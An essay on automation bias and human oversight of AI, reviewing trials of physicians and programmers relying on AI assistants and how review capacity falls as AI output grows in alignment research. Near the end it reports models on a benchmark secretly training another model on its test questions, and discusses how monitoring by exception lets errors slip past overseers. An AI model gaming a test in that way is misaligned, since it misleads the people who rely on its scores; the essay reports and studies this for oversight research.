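Puzzles, film trivia and Lojban grammar are very different from professional work. The closest evidence on experts comes from medicine, where doctors judge AI answers to questions like those they handle every day.

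*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, which included evaluating its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the experimenters had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

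Three other physicians graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The group given error-free advice scored 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If all of the loss came from the three tampered cases, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. The group given error-free advice also listed the right diagnosis first more often (90.5% against 76.1%).

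Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors induced automation bias. Their design doesn't quite establish this, because it had no group working without AI. On the tampered cases, the physicians received bad advice while the other group received good advice, so some of the 14-point difference may be help they missed rather than harm from the errors. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, which did have an unaided group, only a little over a third of the gap between right and wrong advice was harm from the wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues' trial does show that a short course in AI did not enable physicians to reliably spot planted errors.

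In a later study, the errors were the AI's own. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

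When a physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. The figure was 92% when the physician judged that none of the AI's sources supported its answer, and 34.8%, based on only 23 decisions, when at least one seemed to. The physicians rated the sources themselves, so some may have called a source supportive because they already believed the answer. Even so, a researcher who feels reassured by the citations under her AI assistant's answer should probably read them more sceptically.

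The share of advice that people followed can be compared across these studies, although each counted different cases.

| Experiment | Cases counted | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, puzzles | Participant consulted the chatbot | 93% | 80% |
| Shaw and Nave, puzzles with bonuses and feedback | Participant consulted the chatbot | 92% | 58% |
| Recchia and colleagues, law, medicine and grammar | All | about 82% | about 63% |
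| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology | Only the physician or only the AI was right at first | 64% | 35% |

The dermatologists were the hardest to mislead, but they still gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where the AI contradicted it. Committing to an answer beforehand may have helped them, since *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, reports that physicians defer more when they see the AI's suggestion first.

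Harm was much rarer in another medical trial. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) covers 5,264 readings that pathologists made with AI assistance. The AI turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one in 9.1% of them, and the diagnosis got worse in 0.6%. These percentages are a poor measure of how well the pathologists resisted wrong advice, because they are shares of all readings, including those where the AI was right. If an AI errs in 2% of readings and misleads a third of the people who see its errors, it does harm in fewer than 1% of readings.

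Expertise seems to make people somewhat less likely to accept wrong answers from machines. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an online experiment with trained pathology experts, professional experience appeared to reduce reliance on the AI, while time pressure increased it.

### Ignoring good advice

People also make the opposite mistake: psychologists who study advice between humans have long found that people give too much weight to their own opinion. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, though moving halfway would have made them more accurate. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* reports an experiment in which people improved after receiving advice, but by less than they could have, because they took too little account of how good each adviser was.

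The dermatologists sometimes ignored good advice and sometimes followed bad advice. In 171 decisions the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right, and in 61 of these the physician did not adopt the AI's answer. In 48 decisions the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and in 17 of these the physician switched to the AI's answer. The dermatologists lost more right answers by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. Recchia's participants would also have scored higher if they had accepted everything the AI told them.

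General distrust of AI would make a researcher reject more right answers along with the wrong ones, so these experiments don't justify it. But wrongly rejecting an answer and wrongly accepting one affect her authority differently. If she rejects a good answer, the design at least follows her own judgment, however poor, but if she drops a correct view because the AI disagrees, the AI's judgment replaces hers at a point where hers was better.

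The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. It attributes much of the bias to people's preference for mental shortcuts. In one experiment it cites, the 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI.

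### What nobody has tested on alignment researchers

The participants in these experiments were students, online volunteers, pilots and doctors. None were alignment researchers judging an AI's answers about their own designs, so any estimate of how often such researchers would catch wrong answers is a guess.

There are reasons to expect alignment researchers to do better than the doctors. Their job is to look for ways AI systems go wrong, which may make them less trusting, and trust in AI was one of the clearest predictors of accepting its wrong answers. They can also run their own tests on some answers, which a physician reading a written case cannot do.

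In other ways, alignment researchers are worse placed than the people in these studies. The students had gauges that were always right, and the physicians were working on questions with known answers. A researcher who asks an AI what her results mean has nothing comparable to check the answer against. She learns late or never whether she was right, so she gets none of the feedback that doubled the rejection rate in Shaw and Nave's last experiment. She also works on several tasks at once under deadlines, the same conditions that make pilots complacent.

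An experiment could settle some of this by giving researchers an assistant's answers to questions from their own projects, a few of them containing errors that the experimenters already understood. The mismatch that Cooney and colleagues found between a lie detector's description and its code would be a good error to include, because it looked harmless but changed the results a great deal. One group would have to work without the assistant, which no group did in Qazi's trial, so that the experimenters could separate the harm done by wrong answers from the lost benefit of correct ones.

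## What trials of programmers with AI assistants found

Of the groups studied in careful trials, programmers are the most similar to alignment researchers, since much of alignment research is programming. A programmer can also run the code an AI has written and see what it does. Most of the experimenters did not plant wrong answers, so their trials give few detection rates to compare with the physicians'. They measured how long the work took, what people learned from it and how well they understood the result. Several also asked participants how they thought AI was affecting their work, and the answers were sometimes badly wrong.

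### Slower, and sure of being faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, ran in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, in a project they already worked on. The projects were about ten years old and typically contained over a million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to them for five years on average. For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI.

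Defining the tasks in advance matters because AI can change what people count as a task. Earlier workplace trials counted lines of code or completed changes, and AI can raise both without anyone getting more done. Becker and colleagues found that developers produced 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, so a manager who counted lines would have seen a large gain.

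The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time. They forecast that AI would cut their time on the tasks by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%.

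The developers had a decent idea of which tasks would take long. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, where 1 would be perfect). But they misjudged the difference the tool made, even after dozens of hours of using it.

Even on tasks where AI was allowed, the developers could ignore it, and anyone who noticed that it was slowing the work down would presumably have done so. They kept using it because they thought it helped, so Becker and colleagues list over-optimism among the likely causes of the slowdown.

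Why they didn't notice is less clear. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and an easier two hours may feel shorter. Developers also never see the same task done both with and without AI. One estimated that AI had saved three hours when they first used an unfamiliar tool, and another "wasted at least an hour" on an AI solution before deleting it and starting again by hand. Working out the average effect from such experiences would take careful records, which hardly anybody keeps.

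### They still judged the code

Developers in this trial scrutinized the AI's output, unlike people who surrendered to AI answers in the experiments on cognitive surrender. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Three-quarters reported reading every line of AI-written code, all reported having to modify it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. In screen recordings of tasks where they could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The changes they submitted were of similar quality with and without AI.

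These figures can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows which suggestions were wrong. Still, the programmers had effective authority over the code, since they rejected more than half of the suggestions and rewrote much of the rest. However, they were mistaken about how the assistant was affecting them, and they relied on that belief whenever they decided whether to use it.

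A researcher who says she would notice if her assistant were making her work worse is making the same kind of judgment as these developers. They got the direction of the effect wrong even though they had years of experience with the project and could time their work.

Becker and colleagues warned that the slowdown they measured did not show that AI slowed down most developers, or that later models would slow down the same ones. The slowdown was larger on tasks that the developers knew well, where the AI had less to add and lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project. In *Vibe Coding*, a review of the evidence on AI-assisted programming, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) conjecture that AI helps with new code but helps less, or even hinders, with old, complex code. That would explain much of the disagreement between studies, although no study in their review was designed to test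 it.

### Nobody wants to be in the control group

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. It published the results in February, along with reasons not to trust them (METR 2026). The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks took 18% less time when they could use AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers' tasks took 4% less time with AI allowed (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

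The larger problem was which tasks and people the trial included. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part because random assignment would have made them do half their work without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from joining.

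A trial can underestimate the time AI saves if developers leave out tasks they don't want to do by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer dreads doing the first five by hand and submits only the others, the trial will find no saving. One participant described doing roughly this, avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

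Some developers also abandoned tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one completed none of theirs. If developers drop the slowest of these tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. METR concludes that AI was probably speeding these developers up by early 2026, but that its figures are only very weak evidence of how much.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and found an overall speed-up of 6%. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save them at least an hour and 5% on the others, so the developers had some idea of where AI would help. But an hour is more than 12% of any task that takes less than eight hours, which suggests that they again expected too much. TFD then assumed that half of the developers and tasks were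 missing and that AI helped most with those, and estimated a speed-up of about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to lean high, and nobody has the data on the missing tasks needed to check them.

People's own estimates are far higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, which would mean 67% less time. Respondents reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figure, because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a low-priority dashboard.

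The survey and the trial covered different people, and the trial's estimate is probably too low, so the true effect may be somewhere in between. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They knew about the first trial, and METR tentatively guesses that this made their answers more accurate. METR also looked at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and is confident that both had overstated their gains.

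### What refusing to work without AI reveals

One developer in the second trial said "my head's going to explode" if they tried to do too much without AI. In the survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, though METR considers this weak evidence.

None of this shows that these people had lost the ability to work alone. Someone who can finish a job in two hours instead of 20 has good reason to prefer AI, if the estimate is right. METR attributes most of the withheld tasks to higher expectations of how much time AI would save. People also prefer less effort, even when they have lost no skill.

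The withheld tasks are better evidence of how burdensome people now find it to reject an AI's answer. A researcher who rejects one has to get another, often by doing the work herself. In the example from *When Thinking Pays Off*, a person accepts an AI answer with a 71% chance of being right although her own would have had an 85% chance. If the work comes to feel twice as burdensome, she will accept 56%, even though her skill has not changed.

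Programmers' unwillingness to work without AI also makes its effects on them harder to measure. An experiment on how well alignment researchers catch wrong answers would need a group working without the assistant, and it may soon be difficult to recruit one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot of a design that doesn't need such a group. All participants had the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster, and eight hours of active working time. The experimenters randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, participants needed about 4.4 hours to match what participants with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design can measure what a better model adds to work very like an alignment researcher's, but not what the same people would have managed without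 AI.

### Learning a library with and without an assistant

Speed is weak evidence of whether people can still check an AI's work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) tested this more directly. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 people who regularly programmed in Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for making a program do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. All participants could read the instructions and search the web, and half could also use a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that would write a complete and correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

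Participants who used the assistant scored about 50% on the quiz, and those who worked without it scored about 67%. The paper gives the gap as 17%, although the difference it reports, 4.15 points out of 27, is about 15%. The effect is large, at roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. The assistant did not reliably save time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. Everyone who had it finished both tasks, but four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

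The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code) and narrowest on questions about reading code. Debugging is the skill that someone who approves AI-written code needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the gap was widest there because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for those with the assistant, and more of the errors made without AI had to do with how Trio works. One typical error came from passing Trio the wrong kind of object, which is hard to fix without learning which kind it requires.

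Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted nearly all of the assistant's users into six groups.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
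| Had it debug or verify their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

People who kept asking the assistant to find their errors or confirm that their code was right scored lowest. They were also the slowest, so they are unlikely to have been the least diligent. The two people at the bottom of the table used the assistant to write code, much as the four at the top did, and then asked it about that code.

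These groups are tiny and self-selected, so people who asked about concepts might have learned more anyway. The random assignment supports only the overall comparison, in which some thoughtful users offset the rest. Copying the AI's code by hand made no notable difference compared with pasting it, which suggests that spending time on the code doesn't help unless people think about it.

In the first pilot, 35% of participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter still did despite stricter instructions, so Shen and Tamkin switched to a different recruiting platform and checked the screen recordings.

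The study has other limits. The participants were paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as possible, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who would need it next month. The quiz came straight after the tasks, and nobody knows whether the gap would shrink or grow over a year of work. The study also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect newer agents to do more harm to learning because they require less participation from the user.

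### Code that its owner doesn't understand

In a later trial, *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small website where two people could play a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half of the students had an AI agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves. Nobody told the students that questions would follow.

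The agent's users finished faster, and their websites met more of the requirements. Participants then answered twelve questions about their own code while seeing only short extracts of it. Some questions were about which functions the code contained, and others were about what would happen to the website if a certain line changed. The agent's users did much worse, by more than 0.8 standard deviations.

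After that, every student had to add features to their own website with only the chatbot to help. Students who had used the agent did slightly better, but only because they started from better websites. Once Balepur and colleagues accounted for this difference, the students who had written their own code did better.

Among students who used the chatbot, those who knew more about web programming built better websites. Nearly all the students who used the agent built good websites, whatever they knew. In both groups, better-prepared students still scored higher on questions about the code. A laboratory that judged its researchers by the designs they submitted would similarly have trouble telling which of them could defend those designs.

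The seven students who read the agent's changes carefully, accepting them one file at a time, scored 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through without explicit approval. The careful readers also knew more about web programming to begin with, but they still scored lower than the average student who had used the chatbot. Reading was enough for METR's developers, most of whom read every line, to judge the code, perhaps because they had worked on the same code for years.

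Unlike METR's developers, the students correctly judged how the agent affected them. Those who used it reported understanding their code less well. Similarly, participants in Shen and Tamkin's study who had no AI reported learning more than those who had it. People may find it easier to notice that they don't understand something than to estimate how long a task would have taken without AI. The students still preferred the agent. Those who had used the chatbot rated their wish to use the agent on future tasks at 3.9 out of 5, and their wish to use the chatbot again at 2.7.

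The trial compared two kinds of AI help because rules against AI are hard to enforce. Its participants were students who earned course credit for building a toy website. A professional who will have to maintain the code for years might pay more attention.

### Knowing the risk and leaving it out

Security is the part of programming that most resembles alignment, because insecure code usually works in normal use. An insecure login page looks exactly like a safe one until somebody attacks it, so running the program is a poor test of its security.

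Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then watched them build something security-relevant with an AI assistant. None of them put security requirements in their first request to the AI, not even those who had just explained the relevant danger in the interview. They trusted routine and security-critical code about equally. The AI wrote working code but left out protections that nobody had asked for.

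This study consisted of interviews and observations with no comparison group, so it can't show that AI made the engineers less careful. But it does show how good judgment can fail to influence a design. The engineers knew what mattered but didn't mention it in their requests. Similarly, an alignment researcher might know that an honesty test has to establish what the model believes, but ask her assistant only for "a standard honesty test". Her knowledge then won't affect the test unless she remembers to check the answer for that step.

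Review could still catch such gaps, and Bappy and colleagues found that security thinking had moved from writing code to reviewing it. They present this as a problem because security competes with deadlines during review and people apply it less consistently. They also describe an earlier experiment by Perry and others, in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to think it was secure. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found that a larger share of code updates needed revision after companies adopted AI agents. However, the companies had chosen when to adopt them, and other things may have changed at the same time.

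### How lost practice weakens checking

People who rely on an AI get less practice at the work, which makes them worse at noticing when the AI is wrong. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described this problem among people who ran automated industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over is the most difficult part of the job, and the operator now does it rarely, with skills that fade without use.

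The rule for when a check is worth the time suggests how this could reinforce itself. In Lijo's example, a researcher takes five minutes on average to find an error when a draft contains one. If she falls out of practice and takes ten, she should check each draft for longer, and even then about 1.7% of the drafts she passes will contain an error, twice as many as before. If finding an error comes to take her about an hour, she has no reason to start looking, because a one-in-ten chance of saving 590 minutes is worth only 59 minutes, and so she stops practicing altogether.

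Checking becomes less worthwhile as assistants improve. If only one draft in a hundred is wrong, checking stops being worthwhile once an error takes about six minutes to find. A researcher who was barely good enough to check last year's assistant may find this year's not worth checking, and she won't be able to resume if the next one is worse.

The trials support parts of this loop. Shen and Tamkin found that people who use AI while learning develop weaker debugging skills, and Balepur and colleagues found that people who delegate code understand it less. Neither study followed anyone for longer than a couple of hours or tested whether these people later approved more wrong answers. Both also studied skills that people failed to acquire, so they don't show whether experts lose skills they already have. METR's trials don't show this either, because nobody tested how well the developers worked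 without AI before and after months of using it.

### From code to claims about alignment

Programs that don't work often crash, and the people without an assistant learned Trio from those crashes. An alignment researcher rarely gets such a signal, so she is less likely than a programmer to discover that her assistant has misled her or that it isn't saving her time.

Working alone taught the Trio learners a lot because they kept making mistakes and finding out. A researcher who interprets her own results without help may not gain much skill if she never learns whether she was right. The case for practising without AI is therefore strongest for the parts of her work that she can test, such as writing analysis code and trying a detector on known lies. An assistant's errors are also easiest to catch in those parts.

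Alignment researchers are probably more like the people learning Trio than like METR's developers, who could reject more than half of an AI's suggestions because they knew their projects thoroughly. Alignment is a young field whose methods change quickly, and a researcher often has to judge an answer about a kind of test or detector she has never used. If she learns about it mainly by having an assistant apply it, she may miss her first chance to understand it.

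One of Balepur's students asked what the point was of "learning all this when the AI can build it out for you". That is a fair question for a game on a website, because an owner who understands none of the code can still play the game and reject a bad version. The objection is weaker for an honesty test. Nobody can tell just by running the test whether it measures honesty, so somebody has to understand why it would.

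Bainbridge also observed that the first people to operate an automated plant still have the skills they acquired when they ran it by hand, but their successors will not. The same may happen in alignment laboratories. Many of today's senior researchers learned their trade before AI could do much of it, so current experience may overstate how well people can supervise AI research. Bappy and colleagues offer some evidence against this worry, at least for programmers. They compared engineers who had trained before AI assistants existed with others who had used them throughout their careers, and the first group did not reliably do better on security. With only 15 engineers, though, the study could have missed a considerable difference.

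## What happens to review when AI output grows

Most of the developers in METR's first trial said they read every line of code their AI wrote. A reviewer can do that only while there are few enough lines. If the AI produces several times as much work and her hours stay the same, she has to read faster, skip some of the work or let it pile up, even if she could understand any single answer.

In Lijo's example, one draft in ten is wrong and each draft deserves about twelve minutes of checking. If she has eight hours a week for checking, she can handle 40 drafts. The table shows what happens if the assistant produces more drafts while its error rate and her eight hours stay the same.

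| Drafts per week | Minutes for each | Share of wrong drafts she catches | Wrong drafts that get past her each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 91% | 0.4 |
| 113 (2.83 times as many) | 4.2 | 57% | 4.8 |
| 320 (8 times as many) | 1.5 | 26% | 24 |

In the second row, output nearly triples, but about 13 times as many wrong drafts get past her, because more of them arrive and she catches a smaller share. To bring the number she misses back down to 0.4, the assistant's error rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.75%.

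A researcher who no longer writes code can spend that time reviewing. But if she used to review one day in five, this can increase her reviewing time at most fivefold, and only once.

Faster AI production also increases the pressure to cut review. Suppose a piece of work takes eight hours to produce and two to review. Halving the review saves one hour in ten. If an AI makes production eight times as fast, the same work takes one hour to produce and two to review, so halving the review saves one hour in three. The review is still as necessary as it was before.

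### Fewer comments on more code

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) looked for signs of overstretched review in open-source AI projects. They studied 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations, and compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Their unit of analysis was the pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can review before the project merges it. The projects merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests per quarter.

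Among 337 regular contributors, the median person submitted about 6,300 lines of code in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026, an increase of 183%. Bodkin and colleagues identified AI use from traces that some tools leave, such as a note that Claude Code generated a change. By the end of that period, they found traces in 17% of pull requests, which is a minimum because many tools leave none. Contributors with no detected AI use also submitted 2.3 times as much code as before, and some of them were probably using AI too.

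One measure of review was the share of merged changes that at least one person other than the author had formally reviewed. Another, for the reviewed changes, was the number of comments human reviewers attached to particular lines, per thousand lines changed.

| Type of change | Period | Reviewed by another person | Human comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts | Early 2024 | 77–78% | 3.96 |
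| Ordinary accounts, no AI detected | June 2026 | 79% | 1.82 |
| Ordinary accounts, AI detected | June 2026 | 71% | 1.44 |
| Very high-volume accounts | Early 2024 | 44–55% | 1.4–2.2 |
| Very high-volume accounts | June 2026 | 20% | 0.80 |

Comments per line fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate for changes without detected AI and to 36% of that rate for AI-assisted changes. The review rate for changes without detected AI barely moved, so a laboratory that tracked only whether someone had reviewed each change would have seen almost no sign of a problem in that group.

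The 42 high-volume accounts, which use automation to submit changes, each merged at least 300 in some quarter. Their share of all merged changes rose from about 5% to 15%. Bodkin and colleagues did not check how much of this work AI had written. New projects entering the data also explain part of the fall in the review rate they measured, since the rate in June 2026 was 44% in repositories that were active throughout.

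### Does the arithmetic explain the fall?

If contributors submit 2.83 times as much code and reviewers write the same number of comments, comments per line should fall to 1 ÷ 2.83, or about 35% of the earlier rate. This is close to the 36% for AI-assisted changes, but the match is only suggestive, partly because the figures describe different groups. The 2.83 is the median increase for a few hundred regular contributors, while the comment rates pool changes from tens of thousands of people.

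Human review comments roughly doubled between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, while the amount of reviewed code grew more than fourfold. Multiplying Bodkin and colleagues' monthly comment rates by the number of lines they cover gives about 54,000 comments in the earlier quarter and 108,000 in the later one, excluding the high-volume accounts.

The same figures also allow a less alarming reading. Comments per change fell by only about a fifth, from about 1.45 to 1.14, while the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to 630. If AI just takes more lines to do the same job, reviewers may be nearly as attentive as before. But if the extra lines hold new ideas and decisions, each decision gets less than half the scrutiny it used to.

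Some of the growth in lines of code is probably wordiness. Developers in METR's study wrote 47% more lines for the same amount of forecast work when they could use AI. If the open-source contributors' code became wordier by the same amount, 2.83 times the lines would be about 1.9 times the work. With the same total number of review comments, each unit of work would then get 52% as many as before. Bodkin and colleagues also counted program-generated files and files copied from other projects, which nobody would normally read line by line.

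Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention. A reviewer may read carefully and have nothing to add because the code is good or because an automated tool has already flagged the small problems. The data can't distinguish these cases from skimming. But newer and more casual projects don't explain the whole decline. Among the 332 repositories active in every quarter of the study, comments per line still fell to 52% of the early rate for changes without detected AI and to 36% for changes with it.

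### How far the laboratories have gone

Open-source projects can show only part of what happens at the companies that build the most capable models, but those companies have published some figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May.

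Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, agrees that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. Kwa still estimates that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output at Anthropic, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with this analysis.

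Other evidence suggests that the work has sped up. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. METR had access to internal data and interviewed staff. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so other people can't easily check the estimate.

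Anthropic warns that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and says code review has already become "a new bottleneck" inside the company. In response, it has another Claude read every proposed change before it merges. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. People had missed these bugs, so the automated reviewer adds something to human review. The test didn't measure how many bugs would get through if the reviewer replaced human review.

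In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also measured how much of its research and development AI carries out, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Bodkin and colleagues report that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the work and at least collaborated on more than 90%. Leading means "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.

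By this definition, about three-quarters of the work still had more human involvement than that. But the definition doesn't require the supervisor to understand what she approves. She could correct an agent's course by noticing that an experiment had crashed and telling it to try again.

Other laboratories have published less that is relevant to review. Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it, but this doesn't show how closely they read it. OpenAI has published measures of how its researchers use coding agents and how often they have to step in. The Information reported in July that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, expected spending on researchers' use of Codex, its coding agent, to match spending on hiring researchers soon. If he is right, the amount of AI work per researcher will be very large, but the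 forecast doesn't cover how much of it anyone will read. Bodkin and colleagues found no leading laboratory that publishes a measure of whether its staff understand what the agents produce.

### When the agents run the experiments

Researchers now have to review more than code. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in alignment, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap a method closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing.

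If a reviewer spent one minute on every ten minutes of the agents' work, she would need 80 hours, about as long as the two researchers spent on the problem. She can check the score far more quickly because people fixed the scoring method in advance, which makes this project unusually easy to review. Even so, she could not tell from the score that the method would fail to carry over cleanly to production-scale models, as Anthropic found.

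A good score can also hide cheating. The Information describes a benchmark that tests how well AI models can improve other models. The models being tested sometimes trained another model on the questions it would later face. A reviewer who looks only at the final score would see an impressive improvement. To catch the cheating, she has to look at the training data, which she is less likely to do when she has ten such projects to review.

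Reviewers sometimes lack the material for a proper check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that do some or all of the steps of research. It found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released either the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) or a log of what the agent did, one of which a reviewer needs to reproduce a run. The sample is small and covers published systems, so it doesn't show what laboratories keep for their own staff. But an outside researcher who builds on such a system would usually have to accept its results or redo the work.

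### Researchers who no longer read the code

Some researchers have described the change in public. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote that people are becoming less able, and less willing, to make research their own when models drive it, and added: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago, and that they now have little choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first one produced. An Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

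This is testimony from a few people, quoted because what they said was striking. Selsam was writing a statement about the risks of AI, so he had a reason to emphasise the danger. METR's developers also showed that people can be badly wrong about how AI affects their own work. But admitting that you don't read your own project's code is unflattering, and it is much easier to know whether you read it than how much time you saved.

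The head of a research group can keep control of code she hasn't read. She has never read everything her staff write, but when a colleague wrote the code, at least one person in the group usually understood it, and she could ask him why he had averaged the scores a certain way. When one agent writes the code and another reviews it, there may be nobody in the group who can answer. She can ask the AI, but she then has to evaluate its answer as well.

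### Steering by exception

The laboratories' own plans rely on people reviewing less of the work. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a series of steps by which organisations adopt AI, and he places Anthropic at the third, moving towards the fourth. At the third step, people manage only by exception, looking at work when something flags a problem. At the fourth, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, most of them started by Claude, and "you steer by intent and monitor by exception".

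Monitoring by exception saves a lot of reading, but the reviewer can't catch more errors than the alarm does. If the alarm flags 80% of wrong answers and she handles every flag perfectly, the other 20% go into the design without her seeing them. These are omission errors, like those of the students in the flight simulator. Her record will show only that she dealt with every flagged problem.

She may then find it hard to tell whether the arrangement is working. Anthropic reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago, and treats this as evidence that Claude's code works. It may well be, but people who read less would also correct less. The company's success rate for coding sessions has the same weakness, because another Claude judges a session successful if the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections. A drop in interventions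 probably reflects both better work and less attention.

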